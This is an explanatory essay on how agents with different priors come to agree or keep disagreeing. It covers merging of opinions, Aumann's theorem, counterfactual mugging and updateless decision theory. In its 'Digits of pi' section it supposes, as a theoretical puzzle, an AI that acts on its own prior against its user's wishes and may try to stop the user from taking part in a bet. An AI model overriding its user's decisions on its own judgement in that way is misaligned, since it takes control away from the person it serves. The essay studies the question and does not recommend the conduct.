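# Persistent disagreement among updateless agents with different priors

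## How agents who update come to agree, and what an updateless agent does instead

An updateless agent chooses a complete plan using the probabilities it started with, then carries out the plan without revising those probabilities. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, have developed the idea since 2009. Most of the theory of rational disagreement concerns agents that revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. Statisticians and economists have shown that such agents tend to end up agreeing, either because they watch the same events for long enough or because each learns something from the other's opinion. Both processes are much less effective at bringing updateless agents with different starting probabilities to agreement, because they work by changing the probabilities that an updateless agent keeps.

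An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any of the evidence. When evidence arrives, the agent can condition on it by Bayes' rule, which means dropping the possibilities the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. The result is its *posterior*. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella" is an action, while "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, and otherwise leave it" is a policy. An *updater* is an agent that uses its current posterior to choose each action, which is how most textbooks picture a rational person.

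### Merging: different priors, the same evidence

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and nobody knows which. Ada gives the 0.7 hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9, and Hugo gives it 0.1. They watch the same tosses.

Ada starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the 0.7 hypothesis, and Hugo starts with odds of 1 to 9. A head is 7/3 times as likely if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails, so by Bayes' rule each head multiplies both agents' odds by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. A head and a tail cancel, so the total change in each agent's odds depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up.

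| Heads minus tails | Ada's probability for 0.7 | Hugo's probability for 0.7 | Ada's odds divided by Hugo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 81 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.377 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.885 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 0.998 | 81 |

If the coin does favour heads, a surplus of ten takes about 25 tosses on average. By then the two agents nearly agree. Ada's odds are still 81 times Hugo's, as the last column shows, and they always will be, because every toss multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor.

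The tosses make the factor of 81 matter less to someone who acts on a posterior. Before the first toss Ada puts the chance of heads at 0.66 and Hugo puts it at 0.34, so she would take an even-money bet on heads and he would refuse it. After ten more heads than tails, both put the chance of heads on the next toss at very nearly 0.70, and they would accept or refuse almost all the same bets on it. They would still disagree about a bet that pays 1,000 to 1 if the coin is the 0.3 kind. Hugo, who gives that about one chance in 530, would take the bet, while Ada, who gives it about one in 43,000, would decline.

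David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962. It concerns two agents with probabilities P and Q over endless sequences of observations. If Q gives probability zero to everything that P gives probability zero, the agent with Q is certain that the two will *merge*, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as the shared data grow. These events include facts about long-run frequencies, not only the next observation. If neither agent rules out what the other thinks possible, both are certain of merging.

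QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves that the agents' forecasts converge by tracking the ratio of the probability one agent gave to the data so far to the probability the other gave. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles to a finite limit above zero. Once it has settled, new data hardly ever favour one agent's forecasts over the other's, which is possible only if the forecasts have become nearly the same. For Ada and Hugo, with a coin that favours heads, the ratio settles at 9, because Ada gave the true hypothesis nine times the weight that Hugo did and so gave the tosses that actually occurred about nine times the probability.

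Agents who don't meet this condition may never come to agree. In QuantEcon's counterexample, one agent is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, so evidence changes neither agent's mind. Their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart forever, and their forecasts for the whole future stay as far apart as probabilities can be. Both agents give positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails, so neither considers any toss impossible, but each rules out the other's long-run frequency. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that the condition is nearly necessary: if an agent gives positive probability to every finite history and its forecasts merge with those of Q, then Q must give probability zero to every event that the agent gives probability zero.

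A more recent version drops the condition but reaches a weaker conclusion. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2024) imagines a sceptic who bets play money against two forecasters at the prices their own forecasts imply, and who may never go into debt. The sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge or the winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. If two dogmatists disagree about a coin, then, the sceptic's winnings will discredit at least one of them, but the result doesn't imply that the discredited forecaster will change their forecasts.

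Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic and an optimist who each spread their prior over every possible bias of a coin, and who initially gave heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin with bias 0.65, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about 0.01, but their forecasts for the whole future still differed by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 80 further runs, with the bias picked at random from the sceptic's prior, the whole-future gap averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. Merging was slowest when the coin almost never landed heads, which the optimist had thought extremely unlikely.

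### Aumann's theorem: the same prior, different evidence

Merging needs a shared stream of evidence, but people who disagree have often seen different things. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that when two people start from the same prior and then receive different private information, their posteriors for an event are equal if those posteriors are *common knowledge* between them.

A fact is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people have common knowledge of an event if they watch it happen and see each other watching, and of their opinions if they tell each other those opinions and trust each other.

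Aumann's short proof represents each person's information as a division of all possible states of the world into cells. The person learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout some set M that contains the true state and splits no cell of either person's division. Each person can then rule out every state outside M, knows that the other can too, and so on without end.

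Suppose it is common knowledge that the two people's posteriors for an event A are q₁ and q₂. Then A takes up a share q₁ of the prior probability of each of the first person's cells inside M. These cells together make up M, so A takes up the same share of M, and q₁ = p(A and M) / p(M), where p is the prior. The same argument for the second person's cells gives q₂ = p(A and M) / p(M), so q₁ = q₂.

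Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as Aumann showed with four equally likely states, 1 to 4. One person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}, and the other can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The event is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. The first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But the second person can't rule out state 3, where the first would be unsure whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The posteriors are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

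People can make their private opinions common knowledge by talking. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that if two agents have a common prior and information partitions with finitely many cells, and they take turns announcing their posteriors, each revising in light of the other's announcements, they reach the same posterior after finitely many steps. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example with nine equally likely states. Bob learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}, and Carly learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. The true state is 1, and they take turns announcing their posteriors for the event {3, 4}.

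Bob announces 1/3 and Carly announces 1/2. Each already expected the other's number, so both repeat their own in the second round. Carly learns Bob's cell from his repetition. If his cell had been {4, 5, 6}, he would have learned from her 1/2 that the state was 4 and become certain. He repeated 1/3 instead, so his cell must be {1, 2, 3}, and Carly moves to 1/3. They reach agreement by using each other's numbers to infer what the other has seen, rather than by compromising.

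For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct such a conversation in which both parties repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. They also showed that the parties can agree on a different opinion from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence, but that such cases have probability zero.

All of this rests on the common prior. Rerun the proof with a prior p₁ for one person and p₂ for the other, and it yields q₁ = p₁(A and M) / p₁(M) and q₂ = p₂(A and M) / p₂(M), with no reason for the two to match. Ada and Hugo are a case in point. They see the same tosses and can compute each other's posteriors, so those posteriors are common knowledge throughout, and they are never equal. Nor would it help them to talk before the first toss. When Ada hears that Hugo's probability is 0.1 she learns nothing about the coin, because his opinion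 rests on no observation that she lacks. Aumann drew the same line himself: reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, and does not where the differences in priors are "innate". (Whether reasonable people can have innate differences of this kind is an old dispute in economics.)

Merging can bring agents with different priors to agreement if they share evidence. Aumann's theorem applies even when agents have different evidence, but only if they share a prior. Agents with different priors therefore have only merging to rely on, and it leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged.

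### Acting on the prior

An updater can afford to forget that ratio. An updateless agent cannot, and a problem that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong shows why. In Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor of perfect honesty can forecast what an agent would do even in situations that never arise. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails it pays the agent 1,000 dollars, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have handed over the 100 on heads. The agent first hears of the game when the coin has already landed heads, and the game will never take place again. (Nesov had the coin the other way round and a prize of 10,000; the smaller prize changes nothing in the argument.)

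Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450 dollars, compared with zero for refusing.

An updater still refuses to pay. It has seen heads, so its posterior for tails is zero, and the 1,000 dollars exist only if the coin landed tails. This leaves a choice between losing 100 dollars and losing nothing. The updater has made no mistake about the facts or the arithmetic. But if someone had offered it a binding contract an hour before the toss to pay on heads, it would have signed. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the two leading theories of rational choice both recommend agreeing to pay before the toss and refusing afterwards. These are causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. In Nesov's game, the agent has no chance to sign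 such a contract before the toss.

An updateless agent pays. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, which gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. It still knows that the coin landed heads and that it will never receive the 1,000 dollars, and if offered a bet on how the coin landed, it would bet on heads.

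Nesov left open whether a benefit that exists only in a course of events that did not happen can count as winning. One commenter on the post argued for paying because, if the coin had landed tails, you would wish you were the kind of person who pays on heads, and to be that kind of person you have to pay when it lands heads. Another replied that the coin has already landed, the game will not repeat, and paying raises nobody's chance of getting anything. Both accept the figure of 450, and learning more about the coin could not settle their disagreement, which is about whether to judge a choice by the policy's value before the toss or the action's value after it.

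A few months after Nesov's puzzle, Wei Dai (2009) set out the general theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, from the position of a computer program that has to choose an output. When the program receives an input, it evaluates each output it could give by how all the worlds it might be running in would go if it gave that output to that input. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets the probability of a world to zero and rescales the rest. Worlds in which its answer makes no difference don't affect its choice. The tails world in Nesov's game does affect it, because there the predictor works out what the program would do on heads.

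In later versions of the theory the agent chooses its whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out. Before receiving any input, the agent computes for every possible policy f the quantity

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It finds the policy f\* for which the total is highest. From then on, whatever input X arrives, it responds with f\*(X). An observation picks out which line of the plan applies and leaves the probabilities in the sum alone. That is the sense of "updateless" throughout: the agent follows the policy that is best by its prior, whatever it has since observed.

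Such an agent still responds to evidence. Wei Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent must state the probability of red before each draw, and it earns a better score the more probability it gave to the colour that came out. By the prior, the best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is also what an updater would do. To see why they agree, define a *branch* as one of the ways things might have gone, as seen from the prior. Suppose that what the agent does on one observation affects payoffs only in the branches where it makes that observation. Then the expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term per observation, and each term is the observation's prior probability times the expected utility of the chosen action given that observation. The agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately, which means choosing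 the same action as an updater. In counterfactual mugging the sum does not split up in this way, because the agent's action on heads determines what it receives on tails. This is a *cross-branch payoff*, a payoff in one branch that depends on what the agent does or would do in another. An updateless agent and an updater with the same prior behave alike when there are no cross-branch payoffs.

Here, the prior still affects what an updateless agent does after it has seen the evidence. Suppose the coin is biased, with prior probability h of heads. The policy of paying is then worth 1,000 × (1 − h) − 100 × h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After seeing heads, an updater refuses to pay whatever h was, while an updateless agent still needs h to decide whether to pay.

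The same goes for its prior about whom it might meet. In a comment on Nesov's post, a reader, Caspian, proposed a mirror-image predictor, which pays only those agents who would refuse the ordinary one. Let p be the prior probability of meeting the mirror-image predictor instead of the ordinary one. Another reader worked out that, with a prize ten times the sum asked for, paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. One reader argued that once the ordinary predictor has turned up, the mirror-image one is too unlikely to matter. Another replied that this reasoning is a form of updating, and that an agent that had fixed its policy in advance would still act on its original p. The reply did not compare agents with different priors, but the 9/29 threshold implies that they can act differently in the same situation. If one updateless agent starts from a p of 0.2 and another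 from 0.4, and both meet the ordinary predictor and see the same coin land heads, the first will pay and the second will refuse.

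## What two updateless agents still disagree about once the evidence is in

Two updateless agents can have the same goals and the same posterior and still disagree about what to do, whereas two agents who update would agree. Counterfactual mugging is the simplest example.

Rosa and Emil are updateless agents who value money the same way. Rosa gives tails a prior probability of 0.5. Emil suspects that someone has weighted the coin, so he gives tails 0.05. As before, the policy of paying loses 100 dollars on heads and wins 1,000 on tails. The policy is again worth 450 dollars by Rosa's prior, but it is worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 100 = −45 dollars by Emil's.

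Rosa and Emil both see the coin land heads. They are certain of it and would accept and refuse the same bets on how it landed, yet Rosa hands over her 100 dollars and Emil keeps his. Nesov's puzzle has only one agent, but the two-agent version needs no further assumptions.

### When the prior odds cancel and when they stay

An agent's *prior odds* are the ratio of the prior probabilities it gives to two branches. To see where they enter, suppose that paying costs L dollars in the heads branch and brings in G dollars in the tails branch. Paying is then the better policy if

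p(tails) × G > p(heads) × L, or equivalently p(tails) / p(heads) > L / G.

Here L / G is 1/10. Rosa's odds for tails are 1 to 1, above that threshold, and Emil's are 1 to 19, below it. If Emil had given tails a probability of 0.2, he would have valued paying at 120 dollars and paid, as Rosa does. Different priors therefore don't guarantee different actions, but for any two different prior odds, some values of L / G fall between them and lead the agents to act differently. With the prize fixed at 1,000 dollars, Emil would pay up to about 52 dollars and Rosa up to 1,000, so they act differently at every price in between.

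If G is zero, there is no cross-branch payoff, so the prior odds cancel and Rosa and Emil both keep their money, as any updating agent would.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a more general condition for a single agent. An updateless agent acts like an updater in one branch if its choice there has a negligible effect on both the expected utility of the other branches and the probabilities of the branches. The effect on probabilities matters when, for example, a predictor visits only agents it expects will pay, because a policy of paying then makes a visit more likely.

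For two agents with the same utility function, this condition separates two kinds of disagreement. If it holds, they can disagree only for the reason updaters do, which is that their posteriors still differ. Abram Demski describes such a case in *Policy Alignment*, a LessWrong post about AI systems that act on a person's behalf. An AI and its user have seen the same evidence about a plan that has no consequences in other branches. The AI thinks the plan will very probably turn out well, and the user thinks it will very probably turn out badly. Demski has to add that there is no time to test who is right, because with enough time, and priors that don't exclude each other's hypotheses, evidence would bring their views together.

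If the condition fails, the agents' choices still depend on their prior odds between the connected branches, however much they learn about which branch they are in. They keep disagreeing as long as their odds lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Evidence from before the branches part

Some evidence does bring Rosa and Emil into agreement. Suppose each thinks the coin is either fair or weighted to land tails only 2% of the time. Rosa is 99.99% sure that it is fair. Emil thinks there is a 1 in 16 chance that it is fair, so his probability of tails is 0.05. Before the toss that counts, they watch ten tosses of the same coin and see five tails.

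An agent can adopt the policy of paying if the record looks like that of a fair coin and refusing otherwise. The predictor works out what the agent would have done on heads. If it does this by imagining the agent seeing the same record, then each record poses a separate problem. Rosa and Emil can solve each one using their probabilities given that record, and merging brings those probabilities together. Five tails in ten raise Emil's odds that the coin is fair from 1:15 to about 22,500:1, so he now values paying at 450 dollars, as Rosa does. If they had seen thirty heads in a row, she would have come to agree with him and both would have refused.

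Whether an updateless agent acts on evidence depends on what the predictor holds fixed, as Demski and his co-authors show with a single agent. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. The predictor asks for 10 dollars and offers 100. In Version A, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration the agent actually saw. The best policy is then to estimate the bias from the demonstration and pay if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. In Version B, the predictor pays out with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying, summed over all the demonstrations it might have seen. The best policy is then to pay regardless of the demonstration. Demski and his co-authors conclude that an updateless agent treats a piece of information as an updater would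 exactly when the predictor's reasoning takes that information as given.

Rosa and Emil will never agree if a stricter predictor pays out on tails only to an agent that would have paid on heads after every possible record. Paying after some records and not others then costs money and earns nothing, so the only sensible policies are to pay always or never. These two policies have the same values as in the original game, whatever the record turns out to be.

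| What both have seen | What the predictor requires | Value of paying, by Rosa's prior | Value of paying, by Emil's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, with no earlier tosses | Payment on heads | 450 | −45 |
| Five tails in ten tosses, then heads | Payment on heads after this record | 450 | 450 |
| Thirty heads, then heads again | Payment on heads after this record | −78 | −78 |
| Either record, then heads | Payment on heads after every record | 450 | −45 |

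(The middle rows give the value of paying once that record has come up. All figures are to the nearest dollar.)

In the last row, Emil has seen five tails in ten tosses and is practically certain that the coin is fair. He agrees that always paying is worth 450 dollars with a fair coin, but he still refuses to pay because his prior gave 15 chances in 16 to a weighted coin, with which always paying loses 78 dollars on average. Under that prior, the expected value of always paying is 15/16 × (−78) + 1/16 × 450 = −45 dollars.

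Demski discusses this sort of discomfort in another LessWrong post, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), which includes a dialogue with an imaginary critic. The critic argues that an updateless agent departs from what an updater would do only when it has a good reason, and that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior may not actually be good. Thought experiments hide this difference because they stipulate that the prior is correct, for instance that the coin is fair. Emil's prior described his situation badly, and he has since found that out. If he still follows his policy, he is doing what the definition of an updateless agent requires, so his behavior is at least as much a reason to doubt the definition as to fault him.

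### Evidence about which branch came up

Further evidence about how the coin landed does not affect Rosa and Emil's disagreement. They could examine the coin, watch a recording of the toss and question witnesses. They would become surer of something they already agree on, but their prior odds would stay at 1 to 1 and 1 to 19.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers an extreme version in which the predictor returns every week, forever, to ask for payment over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have brought the prize every week. Demski points out that an updateless agent faces the same choice as in the single game, with the stakes multiplied, so if it pays once it pays every time. He expects many readers who would happily pay in the first few weeks to feel foolish by the hundredth. By then, with the stakes used here, Rosa will have paid 10,000 dollars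 and Emil nothing, and neither will have learned anything that bears on who was right.

Tossing the same coin again each week would change this. Both agents would have seen the earlier results before the latest toss, and if the predictor took those results as given, Rosa and Emil would soon act alike.

The disagreement can also be about something other than the coin. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updater would. An agent with this prior refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth if the lizards' reward is large enough, even though it can see that it is on Earth. A second agent could agree with it about every coin and every predictor on Earth, but give the lizard world a one-in-a-trillion chance, and pay. Demski worries that the broad prior an agent needs in order to learn will give some weight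 to many strange worlds. We could be confident that two agents with broad priors would act alike only if their priors matched closely on all the strange worlds that matter, or if the effects of those worlds cancelled out.

### Why agreement theorems don't help

Aumann's agreement theorem requires a common prior, which Rosa and Emil don't have. Even if the theorem applied, it wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it concludes that their posteriors are equal, and they already are. Both give heads a posterior of one, and each knows that the other does. They disagree about the value of a policy, which depends on the probabilities they held before the toss.

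A *joint policy* specifies what each of several agents will do on each observation it might make. Its expected utility depends only on the prior, the utility function and the policy itself, not on what anyone has since observed. Two updateless agents with the same prior and utility function therefore rank all joint policies in the same order, even if their observations differ. They don't need common knowledge or conversation to agree on this ranking.

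Suppose Rosa has a partner, Nina, who shares her prior and her utility function but hasn't seen the coin. If they were updaters, Rosa would value paying at −$100, while Nina would value a rule that Rosa pays on heads at $450, and they would disagree until Nina heard the result. As updateless agents, they both value the rule at $450 before and after Nina hears the result. Differences in evidence can make updaters with a common prior disagree until they talk, but they don't affect how these two agents rank policies.

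This requires them to evaluate whole policies. Demski and colleagues describe a game in which an agent that doesn't do this can get a worse result. The agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. An agent that follows Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory chooses each response separately. It presses red if, under its prior, it will probably press red in the other round, so it can end up with 5 dollars. An agent that compares complete policies presses green twice. Two agents with a common prior could also settle for the worse outcome if each chose only its own part of the joint policy. They could also fail to coordinate if two joint policies tied for best and they had no rule for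 breaking the tie.

Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently extended Aumann's theorem from probabilities to decisions, which are what Rosa and Emil disagree about. Their result concerns functions that assign a decision to every body of information a person might have. People are *like-minded* if they all use the same function. A function satisfies the *sure-thing condition* if, whenever it gives the same decision for each of several mutually exclusive pieces of information, it also gives that decision to someone who knows only that one of them is true. Cave and Bacharach showed that if like-minded people use a function that satisfies this condition, and their decisions are common knowledge, the decisions are the same. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the "decision" is a posterior probability calculated from a common prior.

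Rosa and Emil are not like-minded, because given the same information, "heads", one pays and the other refuses. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, whether or not the sure-thing condition holds.

Under the sure-thing principle, an agent that would make the same decision whichever of two outcomes it learned also makes that decision when it learns neither. An updateless agent satisfies this trivially when the decision is which whole policy to endorse, because it endorses the same policy whatever it learns. It can violate the principle when the decision is what to do now. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and asks for 100 dollars. The predictor also pays the agent 1,000 dollars if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An updateless agent pays on both heads and tails, and comes out 900 dollars ahead either way. But if someone asks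 the same agent for 100 dollars without showing it the coin, and no reward depends on the answer, it refuses. An updater's choices can't show this pattern when its options and their payoffs in each state are the same whether or not it sees the coin, because if paying is best given heads and best given tails, it is best on any weighted average of the two.

One could object that being shown nothing is different from being shown something and forgetting which. The same difficulty affects Cave and Bacharach's theorem even without predictors. Bassel Tarbush (2011), in *Agreeing to disagree: a syntactic approach*, illustrates it with a coin in a box. One person looks inside, and a second watches them look. Applying the sure-thing condition to the first person requires asking what they would decide if they knew only "heads or tails". But in both states, the first person knows that the second knows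 that the first has seen the coin. Merging the states would give someone who doesn't know how the coin landed but knows that somebody else knows that they do.

Dov Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, avoids the problem by comparing two people in the same state of the world. His condition says that if Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does, and knows her decision, then he makes the same decision. In Samet's example, Bob and Alice are detectives who trained at the same police academy. Bob goes home at five while Alice works into the night. He can adopt her conclusion without seeing her extra evidence, because he would have drawn the same conclusion from it. (The theorem also requires that the condition could still hold if a third detective were added who never knows more than the other two.) The condition implies that people who know the same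 things make the same decision. Rosa and Emil violate it because they know the same things about the coin and the predictor but decide differently, as detectives from different academies might.

### Digits of pi

An AI that has its user's utility function exactly right can still disagree with the user because of the difference between what an agent knows from its prior and what it has learned since. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski imagines an updateless AI whose prior includes a database of mathematical theorems, including the first million digits of pi. Its user knows at most a hundred digits. A predictor proposes a counterfactual mugging that uses a digit only the AI knows instead of a coin flip.

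The user's prior gives the two outcomes equal probability, so with the stakes used above, the policy of paying is worth 450 dollars to the user. The AI's prior already rules out the outcome that brings the prize, so the policy is worth −100 dollars to the AI. If the predictor approaches the AI, the AI will refuse to pay, and the user will wish it had paid. If the predictor approaches the user, the AI may try to stop the user from taking part.

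Showing the user the digit would not end the disagreement if the user is updateless too. The user would then be as certain of the digit as the AI is, but would still want to pay, because they observed the digit rather than starting with it in their prior. If the AI had started out as ignorant as the user and looked the digit up later, it would have sided with the user, even though it would know the same digit it knows now.

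A commenter on the post thought this was backwards, because an AI that knows the user is about to lose money should step in. Likewise, an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if a user who doesn't know this would rather it didn't. And if the argument for paying is that the predictor was uncertain about the digit when it proposed the game, the commenter asked, why can't the AI follow the same argument?

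Demski replied that the argument requires uncertainty in the agent's prior as well as the predictor's uncertainty, because an agent whose prior already implies that the predictor will ask for money has no reason to pay. The answer therefore depends on whether one uses the user's prior or the AI's. In the lottery case, a user who thinks the AI's beliefs about lottery numbers are reliable will approve of a policy of buying tickets based on them, but otherwise has no reason to want the ticket.

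The lottery is also easier than the digit case because buying the winning ticket in one branch takes nothing away from branches where other numbers win. A user who trusts the AI therefore wants it to use everything it knows. In the mugging, an AI that acts on its knowledge of the digit loses the prize in the branch where the digit is different, and the user's prior gives that branch half the weight. The commenter still thought it strange that someone could be sure the AI knew the digit and not want it to intervene. Paying on heads is strange in the same way, and a reader who rejects one has good reason to reject the other.

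Demski accepted that the example would not persuade anyone who thinks one should refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and offered another. A predictor puts 1,000 dollars in a box if it forecasts that the AI will take only half the money, and 10 dollars if it forecasts that the AI will take everything. The AI's database contains a proof of what the predictor does, so the AI already knows how much is in the box. Taking everything looks better than taking half, so the AI does that and gets 10 dollars. The commenter answered that if the proof were not in the prior, an AI with a good decision theory could get 500 dollars. Demski agreed, as long as the prior still contained enough for the AI to see how the game works.

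## Whether different priors are different beliefs or different values

Rosa and Emil see the same coin land heads, and she pays while he refuses. Everything they do fits two explanations. The more obvious one is that they disagreed about how likely tails was. The other is that both think the coin is fair, and Emil cares less than Rosa about what happens if it lands tails.

Expected utility multiplies the probability of each branch by the value of its outcome, and only the product affects a choice. Suppose Emil gives tails a prior probability of 0.5, as Rosa does, but values a dollar at 1.9 dollars if the coin lands heads and at 0.1 if it lands tails. The policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1.9 × 100 = −45, the same figure as before.

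| Agent | Prior probability of tails | Worth of a dollar on heads | Worth of a dollar on tails | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 450 |
| Emil, who distrusts the coin | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | −45 |
| Emil, who cares less about tails | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | −45 |

The two versions of Emil agree about every other price and prize too. Each pays only when the prize is more than 19 times the price.

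In general, halving a branch's probability and doubling everything at stake there changes no choice. The probabilities then no longer sum to one, but they can be rescaled. Halving Rosa's probability of tails leaves 0.5 for heads and 0.25 for tails, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. If the prize counts double, paying is worth 1/3 × 2,000 − 2/3 × 100 = 600 instead of 450. The rescaling multiplies the value of every policy by the same 4/3, so their ranking stays the same.

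### Probability and utility as one quantity

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found a related result in the 1960s. In their theory, an agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news would be that they are true. Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability V(X), which is the average utility of the ways X could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The ranking stays the same if one replaces both functions with

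P′(X) = P(X) × (c V(X) + d) and V′(X) = (a V(X) + b) / (c V(X) + d),

where ad − bc is positive, c V(X) + d is positive for every X that has some probability, and c V(X) + d equals 1 when X is certain.

If two outcomes each have probability 1/2 and their desirabilities are +1/2 and −1/2, setting b = 0 and the other constants to 1 changes the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4 and the desirabilities to +1/3 and −1. An agent that considers the good and bad outcomes equally likely, and likes one as much as it dislikes the other, therefore has the same preferences as an agent that considers the good outcome three times as likely but dislikes the bad one three times as much as it likes the good one.

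This gives less freedom than the case of Rosa and Emil, where one could pick a separate factor for each branch, because Jeffrey's agent also has preferences about which branch is real. A choice of policy usually doesn't reveal those preferences. Once the zero and unit of desirability are set, a single number fixes how far probability and desirability mix.

Demski calls the replacement "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation" in *Policy Alignment*. He reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, use the word "probutility" for a probability and a utility taken together, as a reminder that the two can't be separated by observing choices. His example is an agent that wants to maximise love and can't value a universe where love isn't real. The agent seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. This could be explained either by an extremely low prior for such a universe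 or by not caring what happens in one.

Demski concludes that a robot meant to do what a person would like doesn't need to work out which part of the person's preferences is belief and which is value. It can choose the action the person would expect to turn out best, which is the same however the preferences are divided. A robot that combines the person's utilities with its own probabilities does have to make the division, and can make it incorrectly.

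### The prior as a measure of caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009) asked whether the prior might be a kind of value. He listed four things that the probability of a possible world could mean. It could be a belief about which world is the only real one, or about which of many real worlds one lives in. It could measure how real each world is. Or all possible worlds could be real, and the probability could measure how much one cares about each.

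Wei Dai thought that all four interpretations are arbitrary. A prior is supposed to describe an agent that has observed nothing, yet any definite prior contains some information. One popular proposal gives higher probability to worlds that shorter computer programs can generate. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an agent without observations has no basis for choosing one. He leaned towards the caring interpretation because arbitrariness is least of a problem there, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. That interpretation also suits an agent that never sets the weight of a world to zero, whatever it sees.

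A commenter objected that if no fact settles which worlds matter, one might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out well. The reply was that people don't get to pick what they care about in this way, just as they don't satisfy their desires by changing their utility function to give everything infinite utility. Most people wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets even if someone proved to them that all possible worlds are real, which suggests that they already care more about worlds with simple and regular laws. The commenter granted that this was a good point, but still felt that his own failures at wishful thinking were evidence about which world he was in.

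*PSA*, a more recent LessWrong post about how to weigh possible worlds, argues that the caring view is unmotivated because our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. This objection is strongest in ordinary cases. It would be strange for Emil to value his own money nineteen times less because a coin landed tails, and much less strange for him to suspect the coin. The world run by lizards is harder to judge. Two agents who give that world different weights have no data that bear on it, and "I don't much care what happens there" seems as good an account of a tiny weight as "I doubt that it exists". David Matolcsi draws roughly the same line in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He keeps probabilities for questions like whether it will rain tomorrow, but for questions like whether we live in a simulation, he drops them and asks what action is at stake.

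### What could separate belief from value

Economists face the same difficulty with *state-dependent utility*, where a prize can be worth more to someone in one state of the world than in another. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to work out a person's probabilities from their choices among bets, but he had to assume that some prizes are worth the same in every state.

Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and someone is indifferent between a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant value, this person gives each case a probability of 1/2. But they are also indifferent between two euros in the first case and one in the second, so if euros have constant value, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2016, first published in 1990) traces a well-known puzzle in Savage's theory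 to the fact that two equivalent descriptions of someone's preferences can treat different acts as constant.

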